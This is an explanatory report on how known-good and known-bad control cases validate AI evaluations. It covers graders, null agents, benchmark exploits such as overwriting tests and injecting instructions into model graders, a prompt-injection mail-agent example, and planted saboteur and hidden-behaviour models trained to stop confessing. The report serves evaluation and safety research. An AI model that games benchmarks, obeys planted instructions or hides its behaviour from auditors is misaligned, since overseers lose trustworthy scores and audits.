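# Positive and negative controls in AI evaluation: known cases, input routes, substitutions and repeatable test conditions

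## What a control is and why an evaluation needs one

In AI testing, a control is a case whose correct result the evaluators know in advance. They run it through the test like any other case and check whether the test returns that result. If it does not, something in the test is at fault, and the scores it gives to other systems are suspect too. The practice comes from experimental science, where chemists, biologists and medical researchers run controls alongside their real samples. AI researchers also use "AI control" to mean measures that restrain a system that might misbehave, but this report uses "control" only for a comparison case.

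### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four main parts. The system under test is the model or agent whose property the evaluators want to measure. An agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. The tasks are the problems or situations the system is given. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the system its tools and records what it does. The grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, turns the system's output into a score.

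Naming the system under test takes care, because the same model can score differently with different tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates a system's identity (name, version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant) from its operational context, which includes the interface, the settings, the auxiliary tools and the limit on tokens or queries. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, similarly explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model act.

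Since the score depends on every part, a low score can mean a missing ability or a broken part. In one case from Anthropic's guide, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the 53-point gain can't be attributed to the repairs alone, but none of it came from a better model.

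High scores have the same weakness. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) left behind by earlier trials. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how CAISI staff used AI tools to find and fix examples of cheating in their own tests. A fault can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic cites tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

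People found most of these faults by reading records of what the systems had done. That works when the reader recognises the fault. A control depends less on luck, because evaluators can see that its result is wrong before they know why.

### Positive and negative controls

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the water in a well contains a certain bacterium. A technician spreads a sample on a plate of nutrient jelly, keeps it in an incubator overnight and looks for colonies. She also prepares two other plates, one with water to which she has added the bacterium and one with sterile water. She can interpret the well plate only if colonies grow on the first of these and not on the second. If nothing grows on the plate with the added bacterium, the jelly or the incubator has failed, and a clear well plate doesn't show that the well is free of the bacterium. If colonies grow on the sterile-water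 plate, something has contaminated the work, and colonies on the well plate don't show that the well contains the bacterium.

The plate with the added bacterium is a positive control, and the plate with sterile water is a negative control. Likewise, in an AI evaluation, a positive control is a case that the evaluators know has the property they are looking for, so the evaluation should report it. A negative control is a case that they know lacks the property, so the evaluation should not report it.

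The term "positive control" can be confusing because "positive" sounds like praise. It means a case known to have the property the test is meant to detect. Evaluators also speak of known-good cases, which should pass the test, and known-bad cases, which should fail it. In a test of ability, the positive control is a correct solution, so it is a known-good case. But a test for a hazard is meant to detect misbehaviour, so its positive control is a known-bad case.

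| | Ability test | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| Property the test looks for | The system can do the task | The system misbehaves |
| Positive control | A correct solution | A system that the evaluators know misbehaves |
| Should it pass? | Yes: it is known-good | No: it is known-bad |
| Negative control | A submission that does not solve the task | A system that the evaluators know does not misbehave |
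| Should it pass? | No: it is known-bad | Yes: it is known-good |

The negative control in an ability test can be as simple as a null agent, which does nothing or gives a fixed answer. The positive control in a hazard test can be a planted-behaviour model, which researchers have trained to misbehave. The phrase "the positive control passed" is best avoided because it describes a good result in an ability test but, in a hazard test, a failure to detect the behaviour the test was built to find.

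The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used cases of both kinds to score entrants in an evaluation. Under its *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan*, entrants submit tests for short Python programs, and NIST runs those tests against three versions of each program: one that is correct, one with a deliberate error, and one without the checks that should catch inputs of the wrong type or value. A good test accepts the first and rejects the other two. If NIST had supplied only the correct version, a test that accepts everything would have looked perfect.

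### A score of zero

In an invented example, a company has an agent that reads an employee's mail, summarises it and drafts replies. Anyone can send the employee a message, so a stranger can write an instruction into one and hope the agent obeys it. The agent must not act on instructions planted in what it reads.

To find out whether it does, the testers set up 50 tasks. In each task, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the day's mail, and one message in the mailbox contains a line telling the agent to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The grader is a program that searches the log of sent mail for that address and counts every match as a violation. The agent completes the test with zero violations, a result that could have more than one explanation.

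The zero could mean that the agent read the line 50 times and ignored it each time, as the company hopes. The same zero would appear if a spam filter had removed the messages, or if the mail tool had cut off long messages before the planted line. It would also appear if the agent's tool for sending mail were broken, or if the agent had sent the invoice as an attachment to a calendar invitation, where the grader does not look. The agent may also have behaved well because the mailbox looked like a test. Models may change their behaviour when something in the input suggests an evaluation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

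A score of zero on an ability test tends to attract attention. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task itself is most likely broken. Evaluators have little reason to look for a fault in a hazard test that returns a zero, because that is the result they wanted.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators addressed this problem decades ago with the concept of assay sensitivity, a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". The definition comes from the standard text, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which is the US edition of a guideline agreed between regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan. EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* is the EU edition.

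The idea matters most where researchers cannot ethically give anyone a placebo because a treatment that prevents death or lasting harm already exists. They then compare the new drug with the established one, called the active control, and try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. If the two groups of patients do equally well, the comparison alone cannot show whether both drugs worked or neither did. Neither drug may have worked in that trial if, for example, the patients did not take their pills or would have recovered anyway.

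Where a placebo is acceptable, the FDA recommends a trial with three arms: the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect, so a new drug that doesn't beat the placebo is probably ineffective. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works.

Without a placebo arm, researchers can argue indirectly for assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones. They have to show that earlier trials of the same design regularly did this and that they ran the new trial the same way. FDA accepts this argument for many infections, where treated patients recover far more often than untreated ones. The agency is much more doubtful about it for depression, anxiety and several other conditions, because effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even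 in well-run trials. An evaluator who trusts a hazard test because it once caught a misbehaving model is making the same indirect argument. The argument weakens as the harness, tasks and grader diverge from those used in the earlier test, and evaluators change these often.

The guideline's remarks on side effects are the part most relevant to the mail agent example. If a trial finds that a harmful event is as rare among patients on the drug as among patients on the placebo, that result shows safety only if we know the trial would have detected the event had the drug caused it. FDA says such a trial should ordinarily include a drug that does cause the event. That drug is a positive control that is also known-bad, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

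For the mail agent, the equivalent is a second agent that obeys planted instructions, run with the same mailbox, mail tools and grader. If the second agent also scores zero, the first agent's zero is no evidence of good behaviour. If it scores 50 out of 50, the planted instructions were arriving, the sending tool worked and the grader could detect at least the plainest kind of violation. The first agent may still have recognised that it was being tested, because the second run checks only the equipment the two runs share.

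FDA also points out that a sponsor has good reason to be careful in a trial meant to show a difference, because careless work tends to hide the difference. In a trial meant to show no difference, poor compliance and misclassified outcomes can push the result towards the one the sponsor wants. I think a developer that tests its own product for a hazard is like the sponsor of the second kind of trial, because each broken part of the test that hides violations improves the product's record.

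### Sensitivity and specificity

One positive control shows that a test can report the property. It does not show how often the test would miss it. For that, evaluators need many known cases, from which they calculate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the evaluation reports. Specificity is the share of cases without the property that the evaluation correctly leaves unreported. (Assay sensitivity, despite the name, is not a rate. It is the ability of a whole trial to tell two treatments apart.)

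Suppose the mail testers run 100 cases whose true answer they know. The agent obeys the planted line in 40 of them and does not in the other 60. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Test reports a violation | Test reports no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed the planted line | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Agent did not obey it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

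Sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%, and specificity is 54/60, or 90%. The test gets 84 of the 100 cases right. Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three figures, because a grader that never reports anything would get 60 right, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searches the web at the right times. A set containing only questions that call for a search would have given a high score to a model that searches for everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer without searching.

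The two rates together show how strongly a single report supports a real violation. In the table, the test reports a violation in 75% of the cases that have one and in 10% of those that do not, so a report is 7.5 times as likely when the violation is real. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, gives a more extreme example in which a system picks the right answer from 100 options about 90% of the time. If it would pick that answer only 1% of the time when the supposed effect is absent, the ratio is 90. But if the wrong options contain cues that give the answer away, the system will be right more than 1% of the time without any effect, and the true ratio is smaller. The paper recommends measuring the rate without the effect with a negative control instead of assuming it, and putting the control through the whole analysis, including any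 rules for selecting results.

What a control measures depends on where it enters the test. If the mail testers hand the grader 100 finished logs, they learn the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but not whether planted mail reaches the agent. If they discard crashed runs before counting violations, they must discard crashed control runs by the same rule. Correction formulas can then use sensitivity and specificity to adjust a raw score, as long as the known cases resemble the unknown ones.

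*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) reports both kinds of error in an AI system that checks scientific work, which it treats as an instrument that needs calibration. Given organic-chemistry material from an instructor, the system at first missed two known deviations and found them only when asked to recheck in a request that claimed authority. It also raised speculative concerns about a version that the researchers had verified as correct. The researchers ran each condition once and call the results exploratory, so the demonstration shows that these errors can occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

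### How far guidance asks for controls

Written guidance on AI evaluation is recent and covers controls only briefly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

The clearest mention of known cases is in *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Meta propose a 27-question questionnaire that the makers of an evaluation can use to document it. As one way to show that an evaluation measures what it claims to, the questionnaire lists pilot studies on known-good and known-bad systems, which show whether the evaluation can tell the two apart. Elsewhere it lists negative controls, meaning changes that should not improve performance. An evaluator may choose other listed options instead of these, such as expert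 review or correlation with an established benchmark.

Bordes and colleagues filled in example cards for three well-known benchmarks, and none reports a pilot on known-good and known-bad systems. As validation, the card for ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures, gives human accuracy. The card for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, notes that experienced programmers wrote them. The card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, reports that the grading model agreed with human preferences 80% of the time. This figure checks the grader against outside answers but does not check the rest of the test.

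*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks more specifically which systems the evaluators piloted, what the pilot was for, and how they checked for unreliable grading before the main run. An evaluator could answer all of these questions even if nobody knew the true behaviour of the systems in the pilot.

A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs, reading transcripts, and checking model graders against human judgements. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This comparison is close to a positive control, with the published score as the known answer, but the published score can contain the same fault as the new one. The guide deals mainly with tests of ability. It excludes tests of how a system is inclined to behave and evaluations of agents,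 although the Network says many of the practices apply to agents too, and the mail agent falls under both exclusions.

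## Testing a benchmark's grader with correct, empty and cheating submissions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, used to compare the scores of many AI systems. Before using it on real systems, its makers can test the grader with known-good and known-bad submissions. They need a reference solution, several other correct solutions, an otherwise correct solution with one fault, an agent that does nothing, and an agent that tries to raise its score without doing the work. The grader should pass the correct solutions and fail everything else. The reference solution comes first because a broken grader that rejects everything would still give the right result on the empty, faulty and cheating submissions.

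Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark for agents needs both for its scores to measure ability. Task validity means that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the makers want to measure. A task lacks this validity if it depends on a website that has since closed, or if the agent can open a file that contains the answer. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the system completed the task.

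The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers these two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, and adds a third part on how benchmark makers report results. Its developers applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven, outcome validity flaws in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. By their assessment, six of the ten had a reference solution or something that could serve as one. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported the score of a trivial agent.

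### The reference solution

The reference solution is an answer that the benchmark's makers wrote or took from a source they trust, such as the developers' fix for a reported software bug. The makers should run it through the whole harness, as they would an agent's answer, not just the grader. If it fails, either nobody can solve the task as it stands or the grader rejects correct work. The cause may be a missing software package, a wrong expected answer or a tolerance that is too tight. The makers should repair or withdraw the task, because otherwise it counts against every system tested.

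A pass by the reference solution is only limited evidence that the grader is correct, because the same people often wrote the solution, the instructions and the grader. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The instructions for one task name one data file, but the reference solution reads another. The reference solution still passes, because the grader compares each submission's output with the reference program's output. An agent that follows the instructions and opens the named file may fail.

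Tu and colleagues found the mismatch with BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and software environment. The benchmark's makers confirmed 12 faults that the tool found, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated audit of this kind covering 168 benchmarks.

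Having somebody other than the author reach the reference answer from the instructions is a better check. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do something close to this for tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer, for example by changing a flight booking. A program first confirms that the reference sequence of tool calls runs without errors. That catches a call to a nonexistent record, but it doesn't show that the customer's instructions contain enough information. A second agent then attempts the task, using as hints the reference calls in shuffled order with some details blanked out. If it reaches the right final state, the task is probably solvable. If it fails, the method generates the task again. The hints make this weaker evidence than an unaided solution, but without them a failure could just mean the task was too hard for the second agent.

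### Other correct solutions

Most tasks for agents have more than one correct answer, and a grader built around the reference solution may reject the others. One task in BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, requires the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. Zhu and colleagues give two queries that answer it, one returning every country tied for the smallest population and the other returning only one of them. When there is a tie, the outputs differ, and the grader accepts only the output that matches the reference. A task in ScienceAgentBench had a more obvious fault. Its instructions called for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grader searched the answer for the drugs' ordinary names.

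To find such faults, the makers need correct solutions that don't derive from the reference. They can ask people who haven't seen it to solve the tasks, or look for correct work among runs that the grader failed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They took 150 public runs marked "fail" from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots, actions and recorded reasoning. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

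| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Agent really failed | Correct work marked wrong | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 runs marked as failures, 16 (10.7%) were correct and another 7 (4.7%) failed because the tasks were broken. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to answer a question about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web, agents ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The audit found no errors in WorkArena's grader, which checks particular records and fields in business software, but it covered only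 24 WorkArena runs, a small sample.

The labels are matters of judgement. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Without screenshots, one of the two language models found 8 cases of correct work marked wrong instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Evaluators who keep only text logs will therefore miss some of their grader's errors.

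Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit cannot show how often these graders pass wrong work. It also cannot give the graders' sensitivity, which requires a count of the correct runs that passed. The effect on an agent's score depends on how often the grader fails it. If a grader marked 60% of an agent's tasks as failed and 10.7% of those failures were correct work, the agent's score would be about 6 points too low.

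OpenAI has found the same kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects. An agent writes a code change, or patch, and the grader runs the project's tests on it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having people filter out unreliable tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the benchmark in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the news site The Decoder, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the 362 problems outside the audit, because models are more likely to fail a problem if its test is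 faulty. The audit figures also come from OpenAI, which curated the benchmark.

When a grader rejects correct work, the benchmark's makers can widen what it accepts or tighten the instructions. Dong and colleagues recommend that the grader check exactly what the task states. The instructions should specify any required format, and the grader should accept other formats if none is required. But a looser grader also accepts more wrong answers. WebArena's grading makes both kinds of error. Five of its 23 audited failures were correct work, yet Zhu and colleagues found that it overestimates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%, partly because it ignores irrelevant material in an answer. After any change, the makers should therefore rerun all their known cases, including those that should fail.

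### The null agent

A null agent has no ability, so its score shows how many points a system can get without any. On a four-option multiple-choice test, an agent that always chooses the same letter should score about 25%. On most agent tasks, a null agent should score zero.

An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the airline's rules and refuse. The grader checks whether the database ends in the right state, which for an impossible request means unchanged, so doing nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline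 tasks.

Another agent, which simply output all the data, scored 40% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% on its shop tasks, because in a few tasks the grader also looked for a required piece of text and accepted it anywhere in the reply. Submitting only the reference solutions would not have exposed the fault, because the reference solution to an impossible request leaves the database exactly as the null agent does.

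One repair is to have the grader check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not change it. Dropping the impossible tasks would also lower the null agent's score, but the benchmark would then no longer test whether agents refuse when they should. If the makers change nothing, they should at least publish the null agent's score beside the others, in line with the checklist, so that readers can see that a score of 40% on the airline tasks is two percentage points higher than that of an agent that does nothing.

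*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that benchmark makers should run a null agent on every task and treat any score above zero as a fault in the grading logic. They should check each task separately because an average can hide a few tasks that give every submission full marks. Null submissions should also include malformed ones. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, a submission that crashed the scoring code received no score, and later steps did not count the missing score as a failure.

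The rule needs changing for a hazard test. In the invented test of a mail-reading agent, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score because it never forwards an invoice. The testers would also have to grade the requested summary, and count a run as good behaviour only if the agent completed the summary without obeying the planted instruction.

Graders that are language models need the same tests. WebArena uses one for some of its tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepted an empty reply when the right answer was that no answer exists. Wang and colleagues report that WebArena's harness inserts the agent's answer directly into the grader's prompt without marking where the grading rules stop and the answer starts, so text in the answer can act as an instruction to the grader. Benchmark makers should therefore test a constant answer that claims the task is complete but contains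 no work. If it passes, they can mark off the agent's text clearly, remove anything that resembles an instruction, make the grader fill in fixed fields, and check its verdicts against simple rules where such rules exist. Whether a constant answer passes depends partly on the grading model, so makers should repeat the test when they change that model.

### The near miss

A near miss is a solution that is correct except for one fault. It is harder to reject than an empty answer, and it resembles the mistakes that capable systems make. In an ability test, the share of near misses that the grader rejects is its specificity on the cases where errors are most likely.

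SWE-bench Verified passed a nearly correct patch for a bug in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values failed when some values were missing. A correct patch drops every pair in which either value is missing. Zhu and colleagues reproduce a patch by an IBM agent that instead drops missing x and y values separately, then stops with an error if the two lists differ in length. The project's test removes x and y values from the same rows, so the lists stay aligned and the patch passes. If only one x value were missing, the patch would stop with an error. If x were missing in one row and y in another, the lists would have equal lengths and the function would pair the wrong values without warning. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents can pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug.

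Test inputs can also be too uniform to expose a fault. KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors and checks them on random numbers against a slower program known to be correct. One of the functions is the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a program that ignored its input and returned 1/n would pass. Another function subtracts 2 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. The output is zero for any input below 2, so such inputs cannot distinguish a correct program from one that always returns zero.

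To find out how much this mattered, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for possible faults in a sample of submitted programs and write a test for each. They checked those tests by hand and ran them on a large set of programs that other researchers had generated. They found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

A grader may also rely on a sign that doesn't prove success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the log can contain commands that the database never executed. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%. Fixing this check was one of the changes, made using the checklist, that reduced CVE-Bench's overestimation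 by 33 percentage points.

Model graders also accept near misses. A WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer is 63 minutes, but the model grader accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

Benchmark makers can produce near misses by breaking one thing in the reference solution, as NIST does with the deliberately faulty programs in its code pilot. For example, they can leave out one requirement, mishandle one kind of input, or answer a slightly different question. Someone must confirm that the result is wrong, because if the change is harmless, the grader will correctly pass it and the pass will look like a grading error. If a near miss passes, the makers should add a test that it fails and the reference solution passes. Each near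 miss checks only the part of the grader that its fault reaches, so it helps to write several for each requirement in the instructions.

### The exploit agent

An exploit agent tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe one for SWE-Lancer, another benchmark of software work. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. The exploit agent replaced the tests with one that always passes and scored 100%.

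In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that such flaws were common. Its exploit agent scored about 100% on six of eight prominent agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks, according to Buntz. In May, Wang and colleagues from the same team described the method and extended it to ten benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through a benchmark's code in three stages. The coding agent works out how the grading runs and where a tested agent's output enters it, searches for eight classes of flaw, then writes and runs an exploit. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real run.

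BenchJack found a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks, and a near-perfect one for all except AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover. The tool reported 219 separate flaws in the following classes.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the grader share files or a running program | Grade outside the agent's environment |
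| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep them off the agent's machine and out of its reach online |
| Agent's text run as code | The grader executes text that the agent supplied | Read it only as data in a fixed format |
| Unprotected model grader | The agent's answer can act as an instruction to the grader | Mark off the answer and check verdicts by rule |
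| Weak text matching | An answer passes if the right text appears anywhere in it | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the grading logic | Some paths skip a check or pass by default | Run a null agent on every task |
| Unverified results | The grader accepts result files that the agent could have written | Compute the results where the agent cannot write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task doesn't need | Grant only the rights it needs |

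Missing isolation and unverified results were the most common main causes, and either can expose every task in a benchmark at once. An unprotected model grader was not the main cause in any of the ten, and neither were excessive permissions, although these can make other flaws worse.

The Berkeley results show what an attacker who knows the benchmark could score. They don't measure how far published scores are inflated, because the team did not re-grade the runs behind those scores. BenchJack had also read the grading code in advance, which a model taking the test would not normally have done.

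Repairing the benchmarks was harder than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit that BenchJack had found. The old exploits then almost always failed, but when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. In benchmarks like these, the agent and the grader work in the same environment. Patching the code doesn't separate them, so the makers have to move the grading elsewhere. On the four benchmarks with better designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), up to three rounds of patching and searching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

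That zero means BenchJack found nothing more, but another search might. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues marked SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and MLE-bench as free of vulnerabilities in their implementation, and the next year BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on all three. A failed search for exploits is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, and benchmark makers should report who or what searched and for how long. They should also resubmit the correct solutions after each patch, since a patch can block exploits but also make the grader reject correct work.

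### Whether an unused exploit matters

Makers of a benchmark may reply that a loophole does no harm if no real agent uses it, and for existing scores they are partly right. If someone has read the records of a run and found no cheating, the loophole is no reason to discard the score. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, separates the question of whether agents can exploit it from whether they did so in ordinary runs. While building it, the researchers ran trials with agents instructed to attack it. They later audited the ordinary runs on its leaderboard, with language models reading every run and people checking each finding that counted.

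Their audit counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal. Attempts that the agent later reversed, or that the system blocked, still count. The published audit data also list eleven borderline cases that the researchers left out of the count, so readers can judge them.

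The objection doesn't justify leaving a loophole open, because some models do take such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite one that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' records of past changes. An agent can also take a shortcut without intending to cheat. In CVE-Bench, one attack counted as successful if anything contacted a certain server. The agents could reach that server directly from their own network, and they passed so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. Once the server refused outside requests, success rates fell by 10%. On τ-bench, an honest agent that gives up on an impossible request gets the same credit as one that applied the airline's rules.

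Reading records also takes a lot of work and must be repeated for every new system, whereas a loophole only has to be fixed once. Benchmark makers who can't fix every flaw should start with those that affect every task and can be exploited without knowing anything about the task. In the Berkeley audit, most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and many of the single-task flaws barely changed the total score.

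## Testing a safety evaluation on models with planted behaviour

The makers of a programming benchmark can test their grader with solutions they know to be correct, but hazard tests have no known answers to check against. For example, when a developer tests a new model for a tendency to sabotage its users' work, nobody knows beforehand whether the model has that tendency.

When researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour, they know what result a safety test should give, so they can check the test against a correct answer they would otherwise lack. They often call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species.

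### Making the planted model

The planted behaviour should be specific enough that two people reading the same reply would agree on whether it is there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback when talking to Anthropic researchers, and another leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. It helps to plant both kinds, because a test that catches constant flattery may miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

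The team planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, so that it would act normally the rest of the time. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had shown the behaviour in tests. The Llama model showed the behaviour when its instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

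Sheshadri and colleagues found that the conversation-trained models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and the document-trained models on about 51%. A test that did little more than ask would have looked effective, so the team trained the models again to stop them confessing, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used conversations from which a language model had edited out the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised the original confessions, and it worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

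Researchers then have to confirm that the behaviour is there, using a method other than the test being evaluated. Otherwise, when the test misses a behaviour, they can't tell whether the test or the training failed. If they discard every model the test misses, the test will look perfect. For each AuditBench model, one language model wrote 50 scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour and another scored the replies. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than Llama did without the added training. The check reused the software that had produced the training conversations, so for the conversation-trained models it may overstate how strongly the behaviour appears in other settings.

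Training can also introduce unintended behaviour. In about 20% of 11,060 early transcripts, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the KTO data, where about 11% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of such replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Without the correction, an investigator could have noticed that a model was odd but missed the planted behaviour, and a loose scoring rule could have counted that as a detection.

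### Choosing negative controls and blinding the evaluators

The obvious negative control is the base model before any planting, but it lacks both the planted behaviour and the extra training, which can make a model erratic in ways unrelated to the behaviour. A second negative control, trained in the same way on harmless material, serves like a placebo in a drug trial to separate the effects of the behaviour from those of the training.

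Such controls proved useful when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit of new models would catch one that was sabotaging the company. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs did things such as deleting data or breaking code, and were not trained to be hard to catch. The researchers also included two benign models, which were the starting version and a copy of it trained further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

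Both benign models misbehaved more than the public Sonnet 4.5. Average misbehaviour scores alone distinguished only one of the three saboteurs from the benign models. If the team had used the public model as its only negative control, those averages would have distinguished all three, and the audit would have looked better than it was.

The person judging the models must not know which ones are saboteurs, because someone who knows may read an ordinary bug as sabotage. In this experiment, Petri, an automated tool in which one model holds test conversations with another, first generated about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to classify five unlabelled models and got all five right. Someone guessing at random would do that once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs.

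Evaluators should count detections and false alarms separately. Here the human auditor found all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two benign models, although he gave each benign model some chance, below 50%, of being a saboteur. The automated agent working alone found only one saboteur. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear evidence, and the scores for those transcripts were usually right, but the evidence was lost when the software averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The human auditor recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Without the planted models, Anthropic could not have learned that the summarising step was at fault.

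### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

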